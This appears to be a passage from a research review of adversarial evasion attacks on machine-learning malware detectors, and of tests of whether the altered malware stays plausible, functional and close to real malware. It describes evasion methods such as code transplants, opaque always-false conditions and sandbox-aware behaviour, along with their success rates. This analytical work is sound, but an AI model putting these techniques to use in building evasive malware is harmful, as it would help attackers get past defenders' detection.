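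The condition is stronger than any single attack needs, because one working program would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues state it this way because an attacker may not know which transformation leads to a particular vector, even if one exists. They add that an attacker who can control only some features exactly can limit the search to those. Android permissions are a natural candidate, since adding one to the manifest requires no new code. But cleaning would remove permissions that the app never uses, so the features that are easiest to control may be the least robust.

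Neither theorem establishes whether the result resembles real malware, because the distribution of ordinary malware, P, appears in neither the objective nor the constraints. Suppose an attacker makes every malicious app in a collection evade the detector by adding the same benign module to each. Every app runs, does its harm and contains only code that real developers wrote, so the attack satisfies every requirement on individual programs. But if no ordinary malware contains that module and the detector has a feature for it, the total variation distance between the generated apps and ordinary malware is 1.

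The generated samples may not have a fixed distribution to compare with P. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that an attack procedure that ignores the defender's model always draws samples from the same distribution. A defender can collect some of these samples and train on them. If the procedure uses the detector, as the optimisation above does, its output changes whenever the defender retrains. A measured distance between generated and ordinary malware then applies to only one version of one detector.

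### How the team checked plausibility

Plausibility is the only condition that refers to a data distribution. It requires a program to look to a person like a valid member of that distribution. Pierazzi and colleagues describe their evasive apps as "realistic and inconspicuous" and offer several kinds of support, but none of it comes from people inspecting the apps.

The team's main argument was that the way they made the apps guarantees plausibility. They inserted complete pieces of code from real benign apps, along with whatever those pieces depend on, rather than isolated calls whose results nothing uses. Only the conditions that stop the inserted code from running were artificial. This method supports the claim that each piece looks like something a developer wrote, but it doesn't show whether an analyst would find it normal for a particular trojan to contain several such pieces, none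 of which ever run.

In early experiments, the attack tended to add too many permissions, a conspicuous change. In the final version, each inserted piece could add at most one new permission, and none that Android's documentation classifies as dangerous. As a further check, the team installed the altered apps on an emulator and started them.

As quantitative evidence, Pierazzi and colleagues compared the evasive apps' size and other statistics with those of benign apps. For each statistic, they marked the range that contains the middle half of benign apps and a wider one that contains 99.7% of them. The vast majority of evasive apps fell within these ranges, although the apps that evaded Sec-SVM tended to have higher values. The wider range is so permissive that an app larger than 99% of benign apps would still fall inside it. They also checked each statistic separately, so an app could be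 near the top of every range and still pass. They call the comparison "just a qualitative analysis" and note that an unusual value would not show that an app is malicious.

Later measurements make "inconspicuous" harder to accept without a human test. In the rerun by Scano and colleagues, the transplant attack changed an average of 913.5 components per app and increased app size by 23.87%. Their own attack changed 8.6 components and increased size by 0.17%. Even the larger changes may not make an app look odd, because an analyst who has only the altered app can't see how much it has grown, and having many components is not unusual in itself.

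Pierazzi and colleagues also compare eleven attacks from different fields, and the evidence for plausibility varies widely among them. Five examples:

| What the attack alters | Support for plausibility |
|---|---|
| Text | Small edits, and a study with users |
| Source code, to disguise its author | A survey of developers |
| PDF malware | A PDF reader can still open the file |
| Windows malware, by appending bytes | None explicitly considered |
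| Android malware, in their own attack | Inserted code comes from real apps; altered apps install and start |

People judged the text and the source code. For the PDF and Android malware, the evidence is largely that the files still open or start. A realistic file has to do that, but many files that do would still look strange to an analyst.

### Does evading a detector require fooling a person?

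Scano and colleagues argue that plausibility should not be a strict requirement, because evading a detector and deceiving an analyst are different goals and malware may need to achieve only the first. They add that nobody had tested the claims of Pierazzi and colleagues with people. They also find the reasoning inconsistent, since Pierazzi's team avoided code obfuscation because it might arouse suspicion, yet placed always-false conditions around their inserted code, which are themselves a form of obfuscation.

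They cite Gilmer and colleagues, who wrote mainly about images, for the distinction between fooling a model and fooling a human. Researchers in that field commonly assumed that an attacker's changes must be too small for a person to notice. Gilmer's team asked which real attackers would face this limit, and sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve.

| Constraint on the attacker | Example |
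|---|---|
| A person cannot tell the altered input from the original | No compelling example found |
| The original content remains recognisable | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must escape a copyright filter |
| The input looks or sounds normal to a person | A hidden command to a voice assistant while someone is listening |
| The input delivers its payload | Spam; malware |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

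Scano and colleagues rely on a sentence about the top row, in which Gilmer and colleagues wrote that they "were unable to find a compelling example that required indistinguishability". Indistinguishability requires comparing an altered input with a particular original. Plausibility involves no original and is much closer to the requirement that an input seem normal, for which Gilmer's team did find examples. The quoted finding is therefore not enough by itself to reject the plausibility requirement.

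Their discussion of malware gives the objection more support. They place malware among attacks that only have to deliver a payload, where human perception may play no role. Someone who writes a malicious program controls all of it and needs it to work. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that such a person would start from a randomly chosen known sample, let alone make only small changes to the detector's features. Sophisticated malware writers already produce viruses that encrypt their contents and vary the code that decrypts them, even though an analyst would presumably find such a program suspicious.

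This argument is also a reason not to treat generated samples as a survey of what criminals might do. Most attacks in the research literature alter existing malware with a fixed set of changes. The resulting programs would cover only a small part of what a malware author could write, even if all of them were realistic.

An attacker may not need to alter anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. For malware, this means using a program that the detector happens to miss. Such a program is as realistic as any in the test set, because it is one of them. In the experiments by Pierazzi and colleagues, Sec-SVM forced an attacker to change more features than DREBIN did, but an attacker who changed none was about three times as likely to succeed against Sec-SVM. (Real attackers don't pick programs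 at random from a research dataset, so their chances could be better or worse.)

The best argument for requiring plausibility is that a detector rarely works alone. Security companies employ people who examine suspicious files, and Gilmer and colleagues mention detectors that route malicious files to the right experts. They also concede that a less noticeable attack may give the attacker better deniability or remain usable for longer before anyone discovers it. Pierazzi and colleagues consider a service that produces evasive malware in bulk, where a defender who noticed thousands of heavily obfuscated apps might become suspicious. They say antivirus companies often label a program malicious simply because it is packed or obfuscated.

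That reply shows that looking normal can be useful, but not that evasion depends on it. An analyst examines a file only if something draws attention to it, which is less likely once the detector has labeled it benign. Looking normal therefore probably matters less for getting past the detector than for how long the malware survives afterwards. Where the obstacle is an automatic rule against packed files, researchers can test for it directly, without asking what a person would think of the file.

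For the malware that people do inspect, the useful evidence would be a blind test in which analysts receive generated malware, ordinary malware and benign apps in random order, with about as much time for each as they have at work. The developer survey on disguised source code is a partial precedent, but analysts usually work from compiled programs, which are harder to read.

In such a test, analysts would need to judge separately whether a generated sample looks like a real app and whether it looks malicious. The definition of plausibility doesn't distinguish the two, because malware is also a valid member of the distribution of apps. A sample would count as plausible whether an analyst recognised it as an ordinary trojan, in which case the attacker would have been caught, or took it for a harmless photo app. The second judgement would be evidence that the sample resembles benign software.

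## Do the generated samples still work as malware?

An altered app can evade the detector and look normal to an analyst, yet do nothing harmful when run. Such an app is no longer malware, so how much it differs from ordinary malware matters little, and labelling it benign is not much of a mistake.

Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints, one of which is that the malware must keep its behaviour. Researchers who produce actual programs generally claim to meet this constraint, but some test it much more rigorously than others.

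### What each test can miss

A trojan might pose as a torch app while a background service reads the user's text messages and sends any bank codes to a server. After an attack alters the app, a researcher wants to know whether it still steals the codes.

The easiest check is whether the altered contents can be repackaged, meaning put back into a single app file. The next is whether Android will install that file. Scano and colleagues call these smoke tests. Both can reveal a badly damaged file, but neither runs any of the app's code.

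Launching the app shows that the torch screen opens. Android checks the code of each class only when it loads that class, so a broken messaging service can go unnoticed until something starts it. A researcher can also use the app for a while and look for fatal errors in the phone's log. This would reveal a service that crashes, but not one that never starts or that runs without sending anything.

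The most demanding check is to record which operating-system functions the original and altered apps call, then compare these traces. If the original reads messages and opens a network connection, the altered app should too.

Scano and colleagues reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android detectors. All ten teams checked whether the modified apps could be repackaged, and two checked nothing else. None compared execution traces. Those who ran the apps often opened a few by hand or used a tool that taps the screen at random. None of the teams released the code for its functionality test.

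Comparing traces still doesn't prove that the malware works. Scano and colleagues monitor only functions relevant to security, such as those for storage, networking and communication between components. An altered app passes if it calls every monitored function that the original called, even if the order of the calls or the data they carry differs. If a trojan's server has shut down, neither version may get as far as stealing anything, so the altered one could pass without doing harm. Calling a sample "functional" therefore means only that the test found no loss of behaviour compared with the original.

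Testing in a sandbox can also distort the results. *MLRan* (2025), a dataset of ransomware behaviour, describes samples that change what they do, wait, or quit when they detect a sandbox. If the original and altered programs both quit early, a comparison finds no difference between them, and if only one does, the altered program may look broken when it isn't. Most malware may not need a long run. *MLRan* cites a 2021 finding by Küchler and colleagues that 98% of the code blocks that samples execute run within the first two minutes. But a trojan that waits for a text message from a bank could take much longer to show its malicious behaviour.

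### Rerunning the Android attacks

In June 2026, Scano and colleagues published a comparison of their own attack, DroidBreaker, with three earlier ones. The first was the transplant attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. The second was ADE, from *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* by Li and Li (2020), who said that it alters malware "without ruining its malicious functionality". ADE adds or disguises individual components instead of transplanting large pieces of code. The third was AdvDroidZero, which He, Xia and colleagues (2023) designed for an attacker who doesn't know the detector's features, parameters or training data. It also inserts components from benign apps.

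The comparison covers a white-box setting, where the attacker knows how the detector works internally, and a black-box setting, where the attacker can only submit apps and see the detector's scores. The team used 100 malicious apps from the APG dataset in the white-box setting, and 100 each from APG and ELSA in the black-box setting.

The team ran the smoke tests on all the altered apps and the runtime tests on a random 50 from each attack. Each original and its altered version ran for four minutes on a physical phone, while a tool went through the app's screens in a fixed order so that both versions received the same inputs. They used a physical phone because some malware hides its behaviour on emulators and some apps won't install on them.

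| Attack | Setting | Passed smoke tests | Ran without fatal errors | Made the same monitored calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | White-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Pierazzi and colleagues, original code | White-box | 4 of 100 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The same, after one repair | White-box | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| The same, after two repairs | White-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 or 38 of 50 |
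| ADE, samples its authors released | White-box | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| DroidBreaker | Black-box | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | Black-box | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

The original code by Pierazzi and colleagues produced four altered apps out of 100 in the attack on DREBIN, and none in the attack on Sec-SVM. The team traced this to an incompatibility between the inserted code and the tool that performs the transplant. After they fixed this, every app installed, but none of the 50 they tested would run, because Android rejected some of the faulty supporting code the tool had added.

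After a second repair, all 50 apps ran without fatal errors. The number that also passed the trace comparison is 32 in Scano and colleagues' results table but 38 in their text, so the functional rate is either 64% or 76%. They think the remaining apps failed because the always-false conditions around the added code affected how the apps ran, so some of the original calls no longer happened.

The apps that Pierazzi's team made in 2019 did install and start, so the figure of four out of 100 is weak evidence about them. The attack is sensitive to the versions of several Android development tools, and Scano and colleagues contacted Pierazzi's team and tried several configurations before they settled on one. Their first result shows how hard it is to reuse the published code years later. The result after both repairs better indicates how well the method works.

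The team could not get ADE to produce any valid app from their own data, so they tested 50 samples that Li and Li had released, pairing each with its original. The result therefore doesn't depend on whether the team ran the attack correctly. Thirty of the samples crashed, and another 12 ran but did not make all of the original's monitored calls. In some cases, the attack had renamed part of the code without updating everything that referred to it. Li and Li had reported that their attacks noticeably reduced detection by the antivirus engines on VirusTotal. If the files behind that result broke at a similar rate, many of the missed detections involved programs that could no longer do what the malware did.

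### What broken samples do to the success rate

AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN with 84% of the APG apps when it could query the detector up to 40 times. Scano and colleagues multiplied this rate by the attack's average functional rate and got about 48%. The same correction lowers DroidBreaker's success rate from 94% to 86%, so its lead over AdvDroidZero grows from 10 percentage points to 38.

The corrected rate is an estimate, because the team did not run every evasive app. Multiplying the two rates assumes that evasive samples are as likely to work as the others, which may be wrong if apps that need many changes to evade the detector break more often. The functional rate is also an average over two datasets, but AdvDroidZero changed far more components per app on ELSA than on APG. If larger changes break more apps, the correction lowers the rate too much for APG and too little for ELSA.

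With 28 successes in 50 tests, the 95% confidence interval for the functional rate is about 42% to 69%, which gives a range of 35% to 58% for the corrected success rate. The estimate may also be too high, because AdvDroidZero failed the smoke tests in 34 of 100 cases. If the 50 apps came only from the other 66, about 37% of all attempts produced a working app.

The distance between working samples and ordinary malware can be bounded with the earlier inequality, TV ≥ s − m, where s is the share of working samples that evade the detector. The corrected rate of 48% is a different quantity, the share of attempts that produce malware that both works and evades the detector. If evasive samples are as likely to work as the others, s is still 84%. DREBIN missed about 15% of the malware in the APG test set, so the lower limit on the distance is 0.69. Excluding the broken samples reduces the estimated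 threat but doesn't change this limit.

### How far the samples depart from their originals

The number of changes per app varies widely between attacks. The white-box averages are for attacks on DREBIN and Sec-SVM, and the black-box averages also cover other detectors.

| Attack | Setting and dataset | Components changed per app | Growth in app size |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroidBreaker | White-box, APG | 8.6 | 0.17% |
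| Pierazzi and colleagues, repaired | White-box, APG | 913.5 | 23.87% |
| DroidBreaker | Black-box, APG | 337 | 0.65% |
| DroidBreaker | Black-box, ELSA | 328 | 0.65% |
| AdvDroidZero | Black-box, APG | 3,817 | About 12% |
| AdvDroidZero | Black-box, ELSA | 9,317 | About 12% |

DroidBreaker changed about 40 times as many components in the black-box setting as in the white-box one. The experimental set-up explains part of the difference, because the black-box attack was allowed more changes and targeted detectors with more features. But an attacker who can't see which features matter will presumably also make some unnecessary changes. So how closely a generated sample resembles its original depends on what the attacker knows about the detector as well as on the method.

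The number of changes is a poor guide to whether an app still works. In each setting, 46 of DroidBreaker's 50 samples still worked, although the number of changes differed greatly. ADE also makes small, targeted changes, and most of its samples broke. DroidBreaker's advantage seems to come from how carefully it makes each change. For example, before searching for an evasive combination, it discards any change that would prevent the app from being rebuilt.

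### How far to trust the comparison

Scano and colleagues designed the functionality test that their own attack, DroidBreaker, passed most often. They examined DroidBreaker's four failures in the white-box setting and attributed none of them to the attack. Two of the apps broke even when the team took them apart and rebuilt them without changes. For the other two, the recording tool could not capture the full trace. The same problems could have affected the rival attacks' apps. If four of AdvDroidZero's failures had such causes, its functional rate would rise from 56% to 64%, still well below DroidBreaker's 92%.

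Some differences between traces could also be due to chance, since a program doesn't behave identically every time it runs. *Tarallo* (2025), which presents an attack on behavioural detectors for Windows, accounts for this by running the original and the altered malware five times each in a sandbox. The attack preserved behaviour in 89% of cases, and chance may explain some of the remaining differences. Rosenberg and colleagues reported a rate of 100% for an earlier attack, but *Tarallo* points out that previous studies did not repeat their runs.

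Comparing two runs of each unaltered app would have been a useful control in the Android comparison, but the published results tables don't include one. DroidBreaker's results suggest that chance differences were uncommon, because nearly all its apps passed and the team found other causes for the failures. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of AdvDroidZero's 22 failures, eight of which involved fatal errors. The exact functional rates for the rival attacks still need an independent check, which should be easier because Scano and colleagues are releasing their test along with the attack.

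### Do altered Windows programs survive better?

Many attacks on Windows detectors write to parts of a file that the program doesn't use, so researchers often argue that the program must still work and do little testing. Demetrio, Coull and colleagues (2021) designed the changes to the Windows file format in *Adversarial EXEmples* on this principle, to avoid the resource-intensive step of running every altered file in a sandbox and discarding those that fail.

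Imran, Appice and Malerba (2024), in *Evaluating Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Machine Learning Models for Windows PE Malware Detection*, evaluated five attacks of this general kind. Four write adversarial bytes into places such as the file's header or the gaps between its sections. The fifth, GAMMA, adds whole sections copied from benign programs. They count an altered file as realistic only if it has a valid format, runs, and stays malicious. They ran ten random files from each attack in VirusTotal's sandbox, and all 50 executed correctly. But they don't report comparing the files' behaviour with that of the originals, so this check shows only that the files are valid and run. To argue that the files stay malicious, they rely on the changes being designed not to alter what the program does.

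GAMMA was the most effective of the five attacks, and its files were also the furthest from their originals. The two least effective attacks produced the files closest to their originals. The Android comparison showed the reverse, with DroidBreaker evading detection more often than AdvDroidZero while making far fewer changes. An attack can therefore evade detection without large changes, and large changes do not always mean that an attack is ineffective.

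Lucas, Sharif and colleagues (2021), in *Malware Makeover*, tackled a harder problem: rewriting instructions that the program executes. They built their attack from existing tools that produce varied but equivalent versions of a program, originally to defend against other kinds of attack. The transformations preserve behaviour in principle, but as with ADE, the code did not always implement the idea correctly. The team had to fix significant bugs in one of the tools and apply some changes more cautiously.

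They checked in three ways whether altered programs still worked. They altered ten benign programs and confirmed by hand that they still did their jobs (the search tool grep, for instance, could still search files). They also altered a stress-testing program, which then passed its own tests. Finally, they ran ten malicious programs in a sandbox before and after alteration. Both times, all ten tried to reach the same network hosts and IP addresses and used the same files, registry keys and system functions.

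Testing on benign programs is sensible because a researcher knows exactly what grep should do but may not know everything a trojan does. The malware sample is small, however. If a quarter of all the altered malware were broken, ten randomly chosen samples would still all work about 6% of the time. The main experiments used 100 malicious programs for each of three detectors, and the strongest versions of the attack evaded the detectors nearly every time.

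Lucas and colleagues also made 200 variants of each program by rewriting it at random. For each detector, at most four of the 100 programs had a variant that evaded it. These detectors therefore still flagged most behaviour-preserving rewrites, and the attack succeeded by searching for the exceptions. Its output would be a highly selected group of programs even if every one worked perfectly.

The Windows figures look better than most of the Android ones, but the tests differ too much to show that Windows malware is easier to alter without breaking it. The tools also face different difficulties. The Android attacks take an app apart and rebuild it, and that step alone broke two of the apps in DroidBreaker's test. A malware author with the source code could avoid that step, and could also test the altered versions and spread only those that work. The functional rate of a research attack therefore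 shows how reliable its tools are, and a low rate does not mean that criminals would release mostly broken malware.

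## How is closeness to real malware measured, and what do the tests find?

Functionality tests compare each altered program with its original. To find out whether generated samples resemble malware in general, researchers have to compare them with other malware. Some measures score one sample at a time, while others compare two groups, and these measures can give conflicting results for the same samples.

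### Scoring one sample at a time

The simplest measure is the distance between a generated sample x′ and its original x. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, list the usual choices, which belong to one family:

‖x′ − x‖ₚ = (Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

Setting p to 2 gives the straight-line distance. By convention, p = 0 means the number of changed features and p = ∞ means the largest single change. DREBIN's features are all 0 or 1, so each changed feature adds 1 to the sum, and nine changed features give a straight-line distance of √9 = 3. The count and the straight-line distance therefore rank samples in the same order. Neither measure takes other malware into account.

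The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a sample lies from the centre of a reference group, allowing for correlated features:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Here μ is the average value of each feature in ordinary malware. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each feature varies and which features vary together. Suppose larger malicious files usually contain more functions, with a correlation of 0.9. A file one standard deviation above average in both size and functions is then 1.03 from the centre. A file one standard deviation above average in size but one below in functions is 4.47 away. The straight-line distance is 1.41 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the second file is much more unusual.

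This measure assumes a single centre. If malware consisted of two very different families of equal size, the centre would lie between them, and a sample there would get a perfect score without resembling either family. The score also can't be calculated when a feature is absent from all the reference malware, because that feature has zero variance and Σ then has no inverse. Yet adding such a feature would make a sample unlike any of the reference malware. Researchers can add a small constant to each variance, but the constant then determines how much a new feature affects the score.

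An estimate of density can handle several families, because a sample needs to be near only some of the reference malware. It averages the sample's similarity to each of n reference samples:

p̂(x) = (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/σ²).

Biggio and colleagues used a term of this kind to pull malware towards benign files. If the width σ is very small, only near-copies of known malware score well, and if it is very large, every sample does. Each sample gets its own score, so the measure also can't show whether a generated set lacks variety.

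Generated samples have to be compared with real malware, and it is easy to choose the wrong reference group when borrowing methods from image research. One published density test compares each image with training images from the class that the classifier assigned to it. A detector labels malware that evades it as benign, so a high score on this test would mean that the sample resembles benign software.

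Drift detectors can have the same problem. CADE uses a neural network to compress each feature vector so that programs of the same class lie close together. For each class, it compares a program's distance from the class centre, d, with the median distance for training programs of that class, d̃:

score = |d − d̃| / (b · d̃), where b is a constant.

Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, tested the drift detector CADE on altered feature vectors of Windows and Android malware. CADE scores each program against every class and keeps the lowest score. Malware that lies about as far from the benign centre as benign programs do therefore counts as normal, however little it resembles other malware.

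Another drift detector, Transcendent, can instead use a program's distance from the boundary between the classes. A program far from both class centres can also be far from the boundary, so CADE may flag it when Transcendent doesn't. Yang and colleagues found that raising the limit on alterations increased the evasion rate against a Windows classifier from about 78% to 100%. But when CADE was also used, very large alterations could reduce overall success because they produced feature patterns unlike anything in CADE's training data.

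### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two groups. It needs a kernel, which is a function k(x, y) that says how similar two samples are. Given n ordinary samples xᵢ and m generated samples yᵢ, the squared MMD is

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

This measure adds the average similarity within each of the two groups, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the groups are alike, a generated sample is about as similar to ordinary malware as to other generated samples, and the result is near zero.

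The linear kernel multiplies two vectors feature by feature and adds the products. With ones and zeros, it counts the features that both programs have. Suppose one feature is present in one of four ordinary samples and in all four generated ones, and everything else is equal. The other features cancel out, which leaves these averages:

| Samples compared | Pairs in which both have the feature | Average similarity |
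|---|---|---|
| Ordinary with ordinary | 1 of 16 | 0.0625 |
| Generated with generated | 16 of 16 | 1 |
| Ordinary with generated | 4 of 16 | 0.25 |

The squared MMD is 0.0625 + 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5625. This equals (1 − 0.25)², the squared difference between the two groups' shares of samples with the feature.

The 16 pairs within a group include each sample paired with itself, which pushes the estimate up. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a version without self-pairs, which gives 0.5 here. That version is correct on average, but it can fall slightly below zero when the groups are nearly identical.

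A linear kernel compares only feature averages, so it can't detect unusual combinations of features. Suppose two features each occur in half of the ordinary malware and half of the generated samples, but always together in the ordinary malware and never together in the generated samples. No program in one group then matches any program in the other, but the linear MMD is zero. The Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), detects the difference and gives a squared MMD of 0.15 when σ is 1. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

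An MMD value means little by itself. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) notes that values computed with different kernels are not comparable. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) notes that a test's result can also depend on how researchers represent the samples. Two teams could therefore correctly report different MMDs for the same malware.

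### The permutation test

Even two random halves of one malware collection will differ slightly. A permutation test checks whether the measured MMD is larger than chance would produce:

1. Calculate the MMD between the ordinary and the generated samples.
2. Pool all the samples and deal them at random into two new groups of the same sizes as before.
3. Calculate the MMD between the new groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle many times. *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) gives 100 to 1,000 as the usual number.
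5. Find the share of shuffles whose MMD is at least as large as the original one. This share is the p-value.

If both groups come from the same distribution, the original grouping into "ordinary" and "generated" is no more special than any shuffle. A small p-value is evidence against a shared distribution, and researchers usually reject that assumption when the p-value is below 0.05. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022), which applies the test to data on microbes, adds 1 to both the count and the number of shuffles to include the original grouping. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is then 1/201, or about 0.005.

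In the example, it is possible to check every grouping instead of shuffling. Five of the eight samples have the feature, and there are 70 ways to choose which four samples form the first group. The MMD is at least as large as the original only when one group has one sample with the feature and the other has four. That happens in 10 of the 70 groupings, so the p-value is about 0.14. Doubling the number of samples without changing the proportions gives a very different result:

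| | Four samples per group | Eight samples per group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary samples with the feature | 1 of 4 | 2 of 8 |
| Generated samples with the feature | 4 of 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Squared MMD | 0.5625 | 0.5625 |
| Possible groupings | 70 | 12,870 |
| Groupings at least as extreme | 10 | 90 |
| p-value | 0.14 | 0.007 |

The measured difference is the same in both tests, but only the larger one rejects the idea that the groups share a distribution. With three samples per group, no result could reject it, because even perfect separation gives a p-value of 2/20, or 0.1. A test that finds no significant difference doesn't establish that generated malware resembles ordinary malware, because it may have had too few samples.

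Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Suppose a feature occurs in 50% of 100,000 ordinary programs and 51% of 100,000 generated ones. The p-value is below 0.0001, although the squared MMD is only 0.0001 and the difference would rarely matter in practice. A useful report therefore gives the p-value, the size of the difference, and the smallest difference the test could reliably have detected.

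### Training a classifier to tell the groups apart

Another approach is to train a classifier to separate generated samples from ordinary malware and test it on samples it hasn't seen. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) explains that if the classifier does better than chance, one can infer that the groups come from different populations. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) suggests using two-sample tests to judge the output of generative models, which is close to the task here.

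The result is easier to interpret than an MMD. If the groups are the same size and the classifier's true accuracy is *a*, the total variation distance between them is at least 2*a* − 1, by the same reasoning as the bound from a detector's error rates. An accuracy of 80% therefore implies a distance of at least 0.6. Researchers can also check which features the classifier uses, which may reveal that it relies on something irrelevant to the attack.

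The main drawback is that samples used for training can't also be used for testing, which leaves less data for each. Accuracy also can only change one sample at a time, which makes small tests less sensitive. With 40 test samples, a classifier has to get 26 right for a p-value below 0.05, since 25 gives about 0.08. If the classifier can't tell the groups apart, they may be alike, or the classifier may be too weak or have had too few training examples.

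Researchers also draw two-dimensional plots, in which each program is a dot and similar programs should lie close together. These plots are useful for spotting duplicates or obvious clusters, but they have to distort distances. For example, four apps that are identical except that each has one feature of its own are all equally far apart in feature space. No flat drawing can keep four points equally far apart, so some pairs will look closer than others.

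A plot also depends on where its vectors come from. Gao and colleagues plotted values from the second-to-last layer of an image classifier and found that the classes were clearly separated for natural images but not for altered ones. The same method applied to a malware detector would tend to place evasive samples near benign programs, because the detector uses that layer's values to label them benign. Their position in the plot would mostly reflect the attack's success.

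### What the tests found on DREBIN

In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) applied the MMD test to Android data. (The Android attack that allowed at most 20 changed features is from a separate paper by Grosse and colleagues.) They argued that altered samples must differ from the training data, because a model would otherwise classify them correctly. They wanted to know how many samples a test needs to detect the difference.

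The study used four attacks on the DREBIN dataset, which was reduced from 545,333 features to 955. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every feature slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes a few influential features one at a time. The other two attacks target support vector machines and decision trees. For each sample size, the study repeated the test 200 times with a Gaussian kernel and a threshold of 0.05. It counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 tests rejected the hypothesis that the samples shared a distribution.

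| Attack | Average change | Samples needed, all apps as reference | Samples needed, malware as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fractional changes across the vector | 50 | 10 |
| JSMA | 2 features | 50 | 50 |
| Support vector machine attack | Fractional changes across the vector | 10 | 10 |
| Decision tree attack | 2 features | 50 | 50 |

The figures in the third column have little to do with malware. Of the 129,013 apps in the dataset, 123,453 were benign, so a random draw of 50 would contain about two malicious apps. The altered samples also came from both classes, and most presumably started as benign apps that the attack made look malicious. A significant result in that column therefore means that altered apps differ from apps in general.

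The last column comes from a further experiment, in which the team separated the samples by class and compared altered malware with ordinary malware. The figure for the decision tree attack is doubtful because the paper's table and text disagree. The table gives 50 samples when the reference is the class the altered samples came from, and failure even with 500 when it is the class the model wrongly assigned. The text says the assigned class works better. For the other three attacks, the figures are the same with either reference class.

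Two of those three results are unsurprising, because FGSM and the support vector machine attack produce values between zero and one. A real app either has a permission or doesn't, so a defender could spot these vectors without a statistical test, as Grosse and colleagues acknowledge. The JSMA result is more informative. JSMA changed only two of 955 features on average, yet the test could reliably distinguish a group of 50 altered samples from ordinary malware. This is possibly because the attack often chose the same influential features, which would make them much more common in the altered group. The paper doesn't report which features changed.

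All of these samples were feature vectors rather than apps that could run. The team let the attacks change any feature, including removing ones the malware might need to work. An attack on real apps could remove fewer features and would add others as side effects, so the number of samples needed might be higher or lower than 50.

The same paper shows that a large MMD is not by itself a sign of an attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the MMD between unaltered training and test images was 0.105. It was 0.14 for images altered by JSMA and 0.281 for images altered by a mild version of FGSM. Mirroring the images gave 0.306, more than either attack. The decision tree attack, which changed about one pixel per image, gave 0.1, slightly less than the unaltered images.

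### Carlini and Wagner's rebuttal

Carlini and Wagner repeated the MMD test on images with a stronger attack, which searches for a very small change that makes a classifier choose a particular wrong label. With 100 altered MNIST digits, the test found no significant difference from natural ones, whereas Grosse and colleagues had needed at most 100 digits to detect the FGSM or JSMA attacks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the test found no significant difference even with all 10,000 test images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that such tests would not detect adversarial examples unless the tests were significantly modified.

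They were right that a test can look effective only because the attack was weak. But their result doesn't mean that altered and natural images follow nearly the same distribution. Their MNIST classifier was correct on 99.4% of natural images and wrong on almost all the altered ones. If every image has one correct label, the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.99. The MMD test failed to detect this almost complete separation, probably because the pixels had changed so little.

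One density test compares an image with the class assigned to it. On CIFAR-10, the altered image scored higher than its original 80% of the time. The malware equivalent would be an altered trojan that looked more typical of benign software than the original looked typical of malware. The trojan would be well disguised, but its score would not be evidence that it resembled other malware.

A third detection method tested for unusual patterns of variation in the pixels. Carlini and Wagner found that it worked on MNIST because the borders of natural digits are almost always completely black, and the attacks had made some border pixels slightly brighter. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the borders unchanged, and the difference didn't appear on CIFAR-10.

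### Does the rebuttal apply to malware?

Gao and colleagues later reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, then showed that a better MMD test could detect the attacks. They attributed the failure to the Gaussian kernel, which treats all pixels alike, and to its untuned width. Their replacement kernel compares images partly by the values in a trained classifier's second-to-last layer. They tuned it on one part of the data and tested it on the rest, since tuning and testing on the same samples would exaggerate the difference. With sets of 500 images, the new test detected attacks more often than the other tests they tried. It also worked when the values came from a different classifier than the one under attack.

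The team also tried feeding features based on Mahalanobis distance into an MMD test, but this did not help, because the test raised false alarms on natural images far more often than the intended 5%. MMD remains in use for this purpose, and *USAD* (2026) includes the classifier-based version as a baseline. The rebuttal is therefore best read as a finding about one kernel, not about whether adversarial samples resemble natural data.

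Its figures don't apply to malware. An image attack can make tiny changes to thousands of pixels, but a DREBIN feature can change only from zero to one or back. The smallest possible change is therefore larger, which may make altered malware easier to detect.

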